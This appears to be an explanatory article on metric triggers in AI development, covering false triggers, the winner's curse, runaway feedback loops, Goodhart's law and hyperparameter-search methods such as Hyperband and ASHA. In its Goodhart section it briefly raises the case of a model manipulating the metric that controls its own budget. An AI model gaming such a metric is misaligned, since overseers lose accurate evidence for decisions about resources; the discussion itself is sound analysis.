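# Metric-triggered escalation: AI evaluation thresholds that automatically release more compute, deployment or money

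## What a metric trigger is and where AI development uses one

A metric trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties an action to a measured value reaching a set level. For example, an AI laboratory might decide to quadruple a model's training budget whenever the model scores at least 80% on a certain test. If a model later scores 81%, the engineers can start the larger run that day without another committee meeting, because the committee approved the increase when it wrote the rule months earlier.

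Rules of this kind govern three resources in AI development: compute (the chips, software and data centres that AI systems need), deployment (making a system available to users) and money. An automatic escalation occurs when a metric trigger increases one of the three without a new decision.

### The five elements of a trigger

The laboratory's rule has five parts, and the laboratory could change any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

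The metric is the quantity measured, here the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, defines a metric as a way to summarise performance on a task and a dataset, usually as a single number. Anything the number leaves out does not affect whether the budget grows.

The threshold is the level at which the trigger acts, and the value compared with it is an estimate. If the model gets 82% of 200 test questions right, ordinary sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 87%, so the model's true rate may well be below the threshold. A trigger that acts when the true value is below the threshold is a false trigger. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed scheme for testing generative AI in companies, guards against this by comparing the threshold with the cautious end of the interval, here about 77%,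 instead of the score itself, so a score of 82% would release nothing.

The action a metric triggers is separate from the measurement. The compliance software described in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) computes a metric, compares it with an acceptance threshold and then checks another setting. For the same metric and threshold, that setting determines whether a failure is only logged, sends an alert or halts the whole process.

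Each increase quadruples the budget, so three increases make it 64 times the original and five make it 1,024 times. The rule applies "whenever" a model passes 80%, and a model that has passed will usually still pass after more training, so the budget can keep growing unless the laboratory raises the threshold, changes the test or allows only one increase per model. The rule also never reduces the budget. Some triggers allow reductions but set a stricter condition for them. *An Auto-Scaling Approach for Serverless Environments Based on a Multi-Expert Consensus Mechanism* (2026) describes a cloud-computing rule that adds capacity if any metric exceeds its upper bound and removes capacity only when all metrics fall below their lower bounds. This is sensible where a shortage of servers means an outage. Applied to a training budget, it would raise spending after one good result and lower it only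 after a full set of bad ones.

The last element is who may stop the action, and how. If the head of safety has a right to halt, the budget grows unless she acts in time, whereas if the rule requires her consent, the budget stays where it is until she gives it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "human in the loop" for the consent arrangement, in which people review and approve actions before a system executes them. Someone who is notified and has an hour to object is not in the loop in that sense.

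### What makes a trigger automatic

A trigger is automatic when nobody has to agree again after the metric is measured. It need not involve software. If a contract binds an investor to pay at a milestone, the payment is automatic even if it requires a dozen signatures, as long as no signatory may refuse. If a program computes the score, compares it with the threshold and prepares the larger run, but a director must still approve the run, the laboratory has a review gate. At a review gate, named people must decide before resources increase, regardless of the metric's value.

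Many arrangements lie between the two. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI systems, describes a range from manual review to fully automated response. It often favours the middle, where software detects a condition and a person decides what to do. In the software-release process set out in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), an AI agent's decision can go ahead unattended if its confidence score meets a threshold, 0.8 in the paper's example, and otherwise goes to a human for approval. The threshold can also change with the agent's past accuracy, so a good record could reduce the number of decisions that reach a person without anyone choosing that reduction at the time.

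All three resources can be released automatically. For compute, successive halving, the procedure at the base of *Hyperband* (2016), repeatedly drops the worse half of a set of training configurations and gives the rest more compute. Moving a run or a candidate model to a larger budget because of its score so far is called promotion. For deployment, *AI Application Operations* describes a monitoring system that detects when incoming data drifts past a preset threshold, retrains the model and puts the new version into service. For money, Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) discloses a $35 billion commitment to OpenAI under which Amazon must buy all the shares it has not yet bought once OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists on a US stock market.

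### Releasing, restricting and review triggers

All of these examples are releasing triggers, meaning that reaching the threshold makes more of something available or obliges someone to provide it. With a restricting trigger, reaching the threshold imposes safeguards, limits or a pause. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form of a restricting trigger. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and deployment or development is delayed if they are not ready. Its main example is a model that can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, surveyed twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of them contain capability thresholds to compare with test results.

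A restricting trigger can also act when a metric falls. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for the most advanced models, with a floor for each of three metrics. The controls that follow a breach include a cap on growth, which rules out new users and wider access to tools. The floors are illustrative, and the figures in the paper's worked example are hypothetical.

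Caution lowers the threshold for a trigger that imposes safeguards and raises it for one that releases compute, deployment or money. Tests of dangerous capabilities can miss what a model is able to do, because a different prompt or better tools might bring out more. The Carnegie Endowment piece therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards apply when a model seems close to the dangerous capability, before there is clear proof. For a releasing trigger, the more serious mistake is to act on a score that makes the model look better than it is, so the buffer there is a higher threshold. An organisation that uses one cut-off on one test for both purposes cannot have both buffers.

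A review trigger prompts people to look more closely, but does not itself release or restrict anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, treats the amount of compute used to train a model as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Because training compute tracks capability only roughly and is an imprecise guide to harm, the article proposes that a large amount should lead to reporting and evaluation before anyone judges whether the model is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of this kind.

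A single scheme can combine these types, as *EnterpriseVal* does by giving each metric two thresholds. A system below the outer threshold fails the minimum standard, while the company may scale a system above the inner threshold without additional controls. The company may deploy a system that falls between the two, but only with enhanced review, sampling or a narrower scope, and with a dated commitment to reach the inner threshold. The scheme also normalises each metric to equal 0 at the outer threshold and 1 at the inner one, and caps it (at 3 in the pilot) so that one very high score can't hide a weak one in the overall average. An all-must-pass rule is a stricter way to prevent this, because it triggers only if every criterion is met.

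### Benchmarks, harnesses and time horizons

The test in the laboratory's rule would most likely be a benchmark. Bengio and colleagues define a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, often designed to represent real-world use. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so the benchmark stands in for them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a high score indicates wider ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts the benchmark is meant to test. Today's training sets are so large that it is hard even to check whether they contain the benchmark's data.

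A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that many AI agent terms lack accepted definitions, and offers the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets the model use tools and act, and either one can change the score.

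The way repeated attempts are scored can by itself determine whether a model meets a threshold. If a model succeeds at each task 75% of the time and gets three attempts, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The laboratory's 80% rule would leave the budget unchanged if all three attempts had to succeed, but quadruple it if one success were enough. Anthropic describes both scoring methods and considers each right for some products.

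A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is expressed in hours instead of percentages. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the 50% version. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

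The figure is based on how long tasks take human experts, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than humans. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

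The measure has wide error bars. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That estimate would have met a trigger threshold of either two or four hours, although the interval extends below both. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a 20-hour threshold could not yet be checked reliably.

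### Target ratios

Some triggers use a target ratio, which is a threshold set on one quantity divided by another, such as benefit per unit of cost, or output against a baseline. Whether a higher or lower ratio is better depends on which quantity is the numerator. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), for example, defines efficiency as the ratio of computing resources used to the quality of the outcome, so a lower figure is better.

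A trigger based on a single score on a fixed test acts only if measured performance rises. A trigger based on a ratio can also act because the denominator has shrunk. Suppose a company will deploy an AI tool more widely once the tool returns $3 for every $1 spent. In its first year the tool brings in $3 million at a cost of $1.2 million, a ratio of 2.5. The company then confines it to the easiest uses, where it brings in $1.6 million at a cost of $0.4 million. The ratio is now 4, so the trigger acts, although the net benefit has fallen from $1.8 million to $1.2 million. The expansion may well return the tool to the harder uses the company just dropped. Where the denominator is a baseline, such as the output of a team working without AI, choosing a less productive team can have the same effect.

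### Why organisations fix the rule in advance

The most obvious reason to use a trigger is speed. Anthropic claims that when a stronger model comes out, teams with ready-made tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of work. A trigger also saves the time people would spend deciding. *AI Application Operations* describes automatic responses to a service slowing down under load, which would come too late to be useful if they had to wait for a meeting.

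A fixed rule also lets people plan. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and so know whether a compute threshold will apply, and a regulator can verify the figure afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment piece makes a similar point about safeguards. A company that expects a capability in a given number of years can hire and build with that date in mind. The piece also argues that people who think a dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it may never come can sign the same conditional commitment, since the second group expects to do little more than run tests. It was written by someone who helped to develop the idea, and it concerns restricting triggers. Its reasoning on agreement applies poorly to releasing triggers, because a sceptic who signs also agrees to pay if the threshold is met.

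The remaining reason is that people don't trust their colleagues or themselves to judge the results fairly. A manager who has spent a year on a project may argue that 76% is good enough, or a rival may dismiss 84% as a fluke. In *EnterpriseVal*, the business owner, the model owner and the risk function agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results, which leaves less room for such arguments. But committing in advance also excludes information that arrives after the rule is written.

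### Where the evidence comes from

No established literature treats metric triggers as one subject. Machine-learning researchers, server engineers, investment lawyers and safety policy writers each have their own type of trigger and their own terms for it, so the evidence differs in kind from field to field.

Theory can show what follows from a fixed threshold under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Training experiments can measure how often an early score leads to the wrong choice of run, but only at the scales and on the tasks tested. Benchmark audits can keep the model constant, change the test set-up and check whether the score crosses a line, but they rarely show whether anyone spent money because of that score. Evidence of what organisations actually did comes from reports of product launches and workplace targets, where the metric is only one of several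 possible causes.

Contracts and company filings give the exact terms of an obligation when the parties publish those terms. Amazon's filing refers to "specified milestones" without naming them, and the attached agreement omits some confidential portions. Safety policies are mostly public and often detailed. They state what a company has committed to do at a threshold, but only its later conduct can show whether it did so.

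## What theory predicts about fixed thresholds and target ratios

The laboratory's rule quadruples a model's training budget when the model scores at least 80%. Suppose a model's true ability is 76%, meaning that it would get 76% right if it answered every question of the kind the test contains. If the laboratory gives it 100 of those questions, chosen at random, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above the model's true ability, so the model can easily reach it by luck. The binomial distribution gives a 21% chance of a false trigger, in which the model gets 80 or more questions right.

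Most laboratories would test more than once. Suppose this one tests ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training, and uses 100 fresh questions each time. A single score of 80% or more quadruples the budget, whatever the other nine scores are. If the model doesn't improve between checkpoints, the chance that all ten scores stay below 80% is 0.79¹⁰, or about 10%, so the budget quadruples about nine times in ten.

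Lengthening the test to 400 questions lowers the chance of a false trigger on one test to about 3%, but the chance of at least one false trigger over ten checkpoints is still a little under 30%.

The scores that set off the trigger are also too high on average. When the 76% model passes the 100-question test, its average score is about 82%. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) names this effect and describes it as a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. It can occur without competition or any bias in the test. A laboratory that plans the larger run around the 82% will be disappointed on average, even if its testers did everything properly.

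### The best of many candidates

Choosing between models adds to the problem. Suppose ten candidates all have a true ability of 76%, and each takes its own test of 100 questions. Each score is right on average, but the highest is too high, because the top candidate usually had good luck. This is the winner's curse, which decision analysts also call the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces the standard figures, which James Smith and Robert Winkler published in 2006. On average, the best of three equal candidates scores 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the best of ten scores 1.54. With 30 candidates the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

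In the laboratory's test, 1.54 standard deviations is about 6.6 points, so the best of the ten would average between 82% and 83%. A rule that promotes the top candidate if it reaches 80% would nearly always promote an unqualified model.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the errors. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score, and its true ability is no higher than that candidate's. The winner's error, meaning its score minus its true ability, is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's error. The best candidate's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

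The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, it will usually win on merit, and its score needs little discount. But the inflation shrinks more slowly as the gaps between candidates widen than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, found an error in their simulation. For three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported. The best candidate wins 73% of the time in that case.

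Candidate models often share one test instead of taking separate ones. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) works out how selection bias builds up in this case. For models of equal ability, the upward bias in the winner's average score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. A laboratory that picks its winner after a quarter of the test therefore faces about twice the bias it would face at the end. The paper also shows that real differences between the models can only reduce the bias.

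When candidates share a test, their errors also tend to move together. If an easy set of questions raises every score equally, the winner is no luckier than the others, so choosing it adds no bias and the laboratory avoids the winner's curse. But the chance of a false trigger is still one in five, and the easy questions may lift all ten candidates over the threshold at once.

### Repeated looks at the same data

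Medical statisticians studied a version of this problem decades ago, because anyone running a trial is tempted to check the results as they come in. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how often a treatment with no effect would eventually appear to work if someone repeatedly tested the accumulating data at the same significance level. At the usual 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to 14.2% after five equally spaced looks at the data, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a figure of nearly 20% for ten looks.

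Ten tests on separate data would give an overall error rate of 40%. Repeated looks at accumulating data raise the error rate less, because each look includes all the earlier data and its result tends to resemble the previous one.

The same difference appears in the laboratory's test. Suppose the laboratory gives one unchanging 76% model ten batches of 100 questions and, after each batch, compares the model's accuracy on all the questions so far with the threshold. The chance of at least one false trigger is about 26%, compared with 90% if each batch is judged alone, because good and bad luck average out as answers accumulate. But training changes the model between checkpoints, so answers from an old checkpoint are weaker evidence about the new one. The laboratory then has to test each checkpoint mostly on fresh answers, which raises the risk back towards 90% unless it requires stronger evidence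 at each look, as trial statisticians do.

All these calculations assume that the trigger acts only once. A rule that keeps running also changes what it measures, and what happens next depends on the direction of that change.

### When more resources lower the metric, and when they raise it

An autoscaler is a program that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. It escalates automatically all day long, and it normally does so without running away. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the manual for the autoscaler in a system that runs software across many servers, gives the formula:

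new copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

In a worked example from Kubernetes (2025), a web application runs 50 copies at a measured load of 90%, against a target of 75%. The formula gives 50 × 90/75 = 60 copies. If demand stays the same, the load on each copy falls to 75% and the autoscaler makes no further change. The loop corrects itself because adding resources lowers the metric that triggered their release.

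Several rules limit how often and how much it changes the number of copies. It checks the load every 15 seconds by default, and takes no action if the ratio of measured to target load is within 10% of 1, so here it would ignore any load between 67.5% and 82.5%. When removing copies, it uses the highest number it calculated over the last five minutes. It adds copies without this wait. If some copies fail to report their load, it assumes values that make the change smaller, whether it is adding or removing copies. The operator also sets a maximum number of copies.

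These precautions matter much less than the direction of the feedback. Suppose the load figure stayed at 90% however many copies were running, perhaps because the operator had chosen a metric that the copies don't affect. The formula would multiply the number of copies by 1.2 every 15 seconds. The number would go from 50 to 60, 72 and 87, and pass 900 within about four minutes if new copies started instantly. Only the operator's maximum would end the growth. The tolerance band wouldn't help because 90% is outside it, the five-minute wait applies only to reductions, and the default speed limit allows the number to double every 15 seconds.

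Under the laboratory's rule, more resources raise the metric, so a model that has passed once will usually pass again. If the starting budget is C₀ and each crossing multiplies it by k, the budget after n crossings is C₀kⁿ, which grows geometrically until it reaches a cap. Diminishing returns don't stop this growth, because the rule requires only that the score be above 80%, and it still is even if the last quadrupling raised it by only a tenth of a point.

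An obvious fix is to raise the threshold after each budget increase. Suppose the score rises 3 points each time the budget quadruples, and the laboratory raises the threshold by 4 points each time. A model that starts at 84% passes the first threshold of 80%. It then passes with 87% against 84%, 90% against 88%, 93% against 92% and 96% against 96%, before failing with 99% against 100%. By then, five increases have made the budget 1,024 times the original. A threshold that rises faster than the score will end the loop, but not necessarily soon. If the threshold rose by only 2 points each time, the loop wouldn't end until the score stopped climbing.

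A waiting period has a similarly limited effect. If the laboratory allows one increase every six months, the budget grows more slowly and people have time to notice, but the sequence of budgets is the same.

The direction of the feedback also affects whether a mistake gets corrected. If a faulty reading makes an autoscaler add ten unnecessary copies, the load on each copy falls below the target, and the autoscaler can remove them within a few minutes. If a lucky score quadruples the budget of the 76% model, the extra training may well raise its true ability to 81%, so that it passes the next test fairly. The record would then show two passes in a row, with no sign that the first budget increase was a false trigger and led to the second.

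### Why a good average can hide a bad last step

A target-ratio rule eventually stops releasing resources if benefits stop keeping up with spending, because cost is in the denominator and the ratio falls. But it usually stops at the wrong level of spending.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project's benefit B depends on its cost C as B = 40√C, with both in thousands of dollars. Doubling the cost then raises the benefit by about 41%. The company doubles C as long as B/C is at least 1.5.

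| Cost | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Net benefit | Return per unit on the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 4.00 | 300 | – |
| 200 | 566 | 2.83 | 366 | 1.66 |
| 400 | 800 | 2.00 | 400 | 1.17 |
| 800 | 1,131 | 1.41 | 331 | 0.83 |

At a cost of 400 the ratio is 2, well above the target, so the company doubles its spending again. The extra 400 brings in only about 331, so net benefit falls from 400 to about 331, and the rule stops one step too late. The early spending was so productive that the average ratio stayed high even after further spending began to return less than it cost.

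Let benefit B = kCᵃ, where C is cost, k is a constant and a is between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish. The average return is B/C = kCᵃ⁻¹. The marginal return, meaning the benefit from one more unit of cost, is dB/dC = akCᵃ⁻¹, which is a times the average. Net benefit, B − C, is greatest where the marginal return is 1, so a × B/C = 1 and B/C = 1/a. Stopping at a target ratio therefore maximizes net benefit only if the target is 1/a.

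In the illustration, a is 0.5 and the right target is 2. With a target of 1.5, even a company that raised spending in tiny steps would continue until the cost reached 711, where net benefit is about 356. With a target of 1, which means expanding as long as the whole project pays for itself, it would continue to 1,600 and end up with no net benefit. The size of the steps also matters, because the rule uses the ratio for money already spent to approve further spending. A company with the correct target of 2 that can only double its spending would find a ratio of exactly 2 at a cost of 400 and double again to 800.

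An organisation that fixes a target ratio in advance is therefore guessing a, usually without realising it. If a is 0.8, the right target is 1.25, and a target of 1.5 stops spending at only about 40% of the best level. If a is 0.3, the right target is about 3.3, and a target of 1.5 allows roughly three times the best level. If a is 1 or more, the average never falls, so the rule never stops spending. Real projects needn't follow a single power curve, so a can change as spending grows. One unit of benefit per unit of cost isn't always the right standard either, because money that has a better use elsewhere should earn more than that here.

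The marginal return would be a better guide than the average, but it is much harder to estimate. Suppose the company can measure benefit to within a standard error of 10%. At a cost of 800, it estimates the average return at about 1.41, give or take 0.14. To estimate the return on the last doubling, it has to subtract one uncertain figure from another. The result is 0.83, give or take 0.35 if the errors are independent, so the company couldn't be at all sure that the last doubling had lost money. The average is steadier and easier to defend, which may be part of its appeal as a target.

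### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Their starting model also describes a releasing trigger well. A decision-maker cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and permits whatever scores at or above a threshold c. The question is how well the permitted items meet the goal.

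In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. Suppose the true abilities of a laboratory's candidates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test has an error of 4 points. The best estimate for a candidate that scores exactly 80% is then about 76%, which is 25/(25 + 16), or 61%, of the way from 70 to 80. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric but say its effects can be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as probably the easiest of the four variants to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Ben-Haim objects that in practice this requires already knowing how the true values are distributed. For a new kind of model, or one at a new scale, both the average and the standard deviation would be guesses.

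The extremal variant arises when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours concerns a similar limit. In other cases the measurement is still accurate, but its relationship to the goal changes. Among models that score between 40% and 70%, a higher score may go with fewer customer complaints, while above 80% the remaining differences may come from obscure questions that no customer would ask. Releasing triggers are especially prone to this problem because an organisation that wants to reward progress will often set the threshold above any score it has seen. *Embedded Agency* notes that the change can be abrupt as a system scales up, which makes it harder to anticipate than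 ordinary noise.

Causal failures come from the decision-maker's own intervention. A teacher who coaches pupils in test technique raises their marks but weakens the link between those marks and what the pupils know. Similarly, a laboratory might notice that models with high scores on a coding test make useful assistants, and then train its next model on exercises in that test's format. The score rises, perhaps past 80%, but the earlier models were useful because of broad training that the new one hasn't had.

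The action a trigger sets off can also break the link. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a developer who uses wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A company faces a similar problem if it expands an AI tool because the first users got $3 of value for each $1 spent. Those users probably had the most to gain, and the expansion brings in everyone else.

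The adversarial variant involves other people who have their own goals. A team that wants more compute and knows the threshold can test ten checkpoints and report the best one. If each checkpoint has a one-in-five chance of a false trigger, this raises the chance to about nine in ten, even if the team reports the score accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the decision-maker's own incentive creates the problem, as in the story (possibly a legend) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A trigger that releases resources always creates such an incentive if the people who produce the metric also receive the resources.

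The model itself could be the adversary and manipulate the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models optimised against a learned stand-in for the real goal. It describes manipulation of that stand-in by its own models as unlikely, because they weren't powerful enough. It says later systems plausibly would be, and that the relationships it measured might then break down. Its curves are therefore a poor basis for predicting what a much stronger model would do to a metric that controls its budget.

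*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that, of the four categories, "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since the noise in a test was there before anyone set a threshold, and no regularity has collapsed. The distinction is still useful for designing a trigger because the remedies differ. A longer test reduces noise, but it won't help if the team has trained the model on the test's format, and it won't reveal how many checkpoints the team tried before reporting one.

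### Why theory gives no sizes

The arithmetic shows the direction of each error, but the size depends on quantities that the theory assumes and that someone has to measure in each case. The one-in-five figure applies to a model four points below the threshold, and a model at 60% would almost never pass by luck. The size of the winner's curse depends on how close the candidates are and how strongly their errors are correlated. How much a wrong target ratio matters depends on the value of a, and the speed of a self-feeding loop depends on how much the score gains from each increase in compute.

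El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often the two are very far apart. Long tails make the strong form more likely. The tail is hard to observe, because a laboratory that has trained twenty models will probably not have seen a mismatch that occurs once in a thousand.

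## Experiments on giving training runs more compute because of an early score

Theory does not determine how large these errors are, but machine-learning researchers have measured some of them in searches for good hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training, such as a model's depth, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples it processes between updates). Researchers can't calculate the best combination, so they try many. Training every candidate to the end would take too much compute, so their software trains all of them briefly and continues with those that have the best early scores. Because the models are small, researchers can sometimes train the rejected candidates to the end as well and count the mistakes.

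### Successive halving with 81 candidates

Despite its name, successive halving can keep any fixed fraction of the candidates. In an example from *Hyperband*, it keeps the best third and triples the compute for each survivor, measured in passes through the training data.

| Rung | Candidates | Units per candidate | Units for the rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
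| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search uses 405 units. Training all 81 candidates for 81 units each would use 6,561, about 16 times as many. The 405 figure assumes that candidates start from scratch at every rung. If the software saves and resumes each run, the 27 survivors of the first rung need only two more units each for the second, and the total falls to 297.

Unlike the laboratory's 80% rule, successive halving promotes candidates by rank. Nine of the 27 candidates on the second rung move to the third and the other 18 drop out, even if all 27 are poor or all are excellent. Because these numbers are fixed, the researcher knows the total compute in advance. The winner's curse inflates the survivors' scores at each rung, but the researcher tests them again at the next rung, after more training.

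The method works only if early scores predict final ones well enough. *Hyperband* makes this precise with a bound on how far each candidate's loss (its error, so lower is better) can be from its final value. The bound shrinks as training continues. Suppose two candidates will end with losses of 0.30 and 0.34. Their order is certain only once each is within 0.02 of its final loss, which is half the gap between the two final losses. Researchers usually don't know how quickly losses will settle or how close the candidates are. If losses settle quickly, they can try many candidates briefly, but if losses settle slowly or the candidates are nearly equal, it is better to train fewer for longer.

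### How Hyperband and ASHA changed the rule

Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting points. In the same example, it runs five searches, which start with 81 candidates at 1 unit each, 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 6 at 27, and 5 trained in full. Together they use 1,701 units, about four times as much as the first search alone. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes this as a hedge against not knowing how well early performance predicts late performance. The last search is ordinary random search, which ignores early scores and so limits the loss when they are misleading. According to *DEHB* (2021), which presents a later variant, Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search.

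Hedging by running Hyperband's full set of searches isn't always worth the extra compute. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the search that began with 27 candidates did best on average over 70 trials, and Hyperband came close. On three harder image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. But on two of them, repeating only the search with the shortest first rung did much better than running the full set, because a little training was enough to identify the good candidates.

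Hyperband also has to wait for every candidate on a rung to finish before it promotes any, so one slow run can leave many machines idle. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced ASHA, an asynchronous version that promotes a candidate as soon as it is in the top third (or another chosen fraction) of those that have finished its rung so far. When three of the 81 candidates have finished, the best of the three moves up, although the other 78 have no scores yet.

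Some of ASHA's early promotions are wrong. Li and colleagues estimate roughly √n wrong promotions among n candidates on the first rung. With 81 candidates that would be about nine, or a third of the 27 promotions. With 10,000 candidates it would be about 100, or 3% of the promotions. While the search continues, ASHA can still promote a candidate it passed over if later results put that candidate in the top third. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that wrong early promotions usually have only a modest effect, partly because candidates often keep a similar order from rung to rung. This pattern comes from the tasks people have tried, and the algorithm can't guarantee it.

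In a test with 25 machines, ASHA evaluated over 1,000 candidates in just over 40 minutes and found a good one in about the time needed to train a single model. In a larger test with 500 machines, it reached a target score about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's tuning service. This comparison may overstate ASHA's advantage, because Li and colleagues left out Vizier's early-stopping rule after learning that its code had a bug. A survey, *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), reports that ASHA often clearly outperforms the versions that wait for all runs in a round to finish.

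Successive halving ends when one candidate is left. ASHA removed this safeguard along with the wait, and in its basic form it adds new candidates until someone stops it. Li and colleagues also point out that a user can remove the cap on compute per candidate, in which case the largest budget keeps growing as candidates advance. When they built ASHA into a commercial product, they made it stop after a fixed number of candidates. They preferred this to a target score or a time limit because choosing either requires knowledge the user may not have.

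### How often a small model picks the right data

In the experiments described so far, the early and late scores come from the same candidate. Developers of large language models more often have to use results from small models to decide how to train a big one. For example, they train small models on several datasets, then train an expensive large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. They rarely find out whether another dataset would have been better for the large model.

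For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 data recipes, which are collections of text that differ in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. For each recipe, they trained models at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. This produced 1,050 models, although below the largest size they stopped the runs with extra seeds early to save compute.

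The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the recipe whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher accuracy, averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. A method's decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it correctly predicts the winner, so guessing would score 50%.

Ranking the recipes by the results of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80% of the time. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute used for the largest one, since both the model and its training data are smaller. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the accuracy of the decisions by roughly the same number of percentage points. For the same compute, a small model trained to the end and a larger one stopped partway were equally accurate guides.

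An accuracy of 80% means that about 60 of the 300 pairs are ranked wrongly. It doesn't mean that the top recipe in the small experiment has an 80% chance of being the best of the 25. It also doesn't measure how much worse a wrongly chosen recipe is, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal recipes counts the same as one between the best and the worst.

The main alternative to ranking at one size is to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts how performance improves with compute. Magnusson and colleagues used this form for the loss L at compute C:

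L(C) = A / C^α + E

A, α and E are constants fitted to several small models. A second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into accuracy. None of the eight versions of this method that were tested gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at one model size with the same compute. In principle the method should do better, because it can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, while a ranking at one size assumes that the order never changes. The recipes' curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. The versions tested were fairly simple, and a better method may still beat the ranking.

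Decision accuracy also varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted the ranking of the recipes with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until they came from partly trained copies of the target models. Rankings on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict with models of any size. A laboratory that used one promotion rule for all ten benchmarks would have very different error rates across them.

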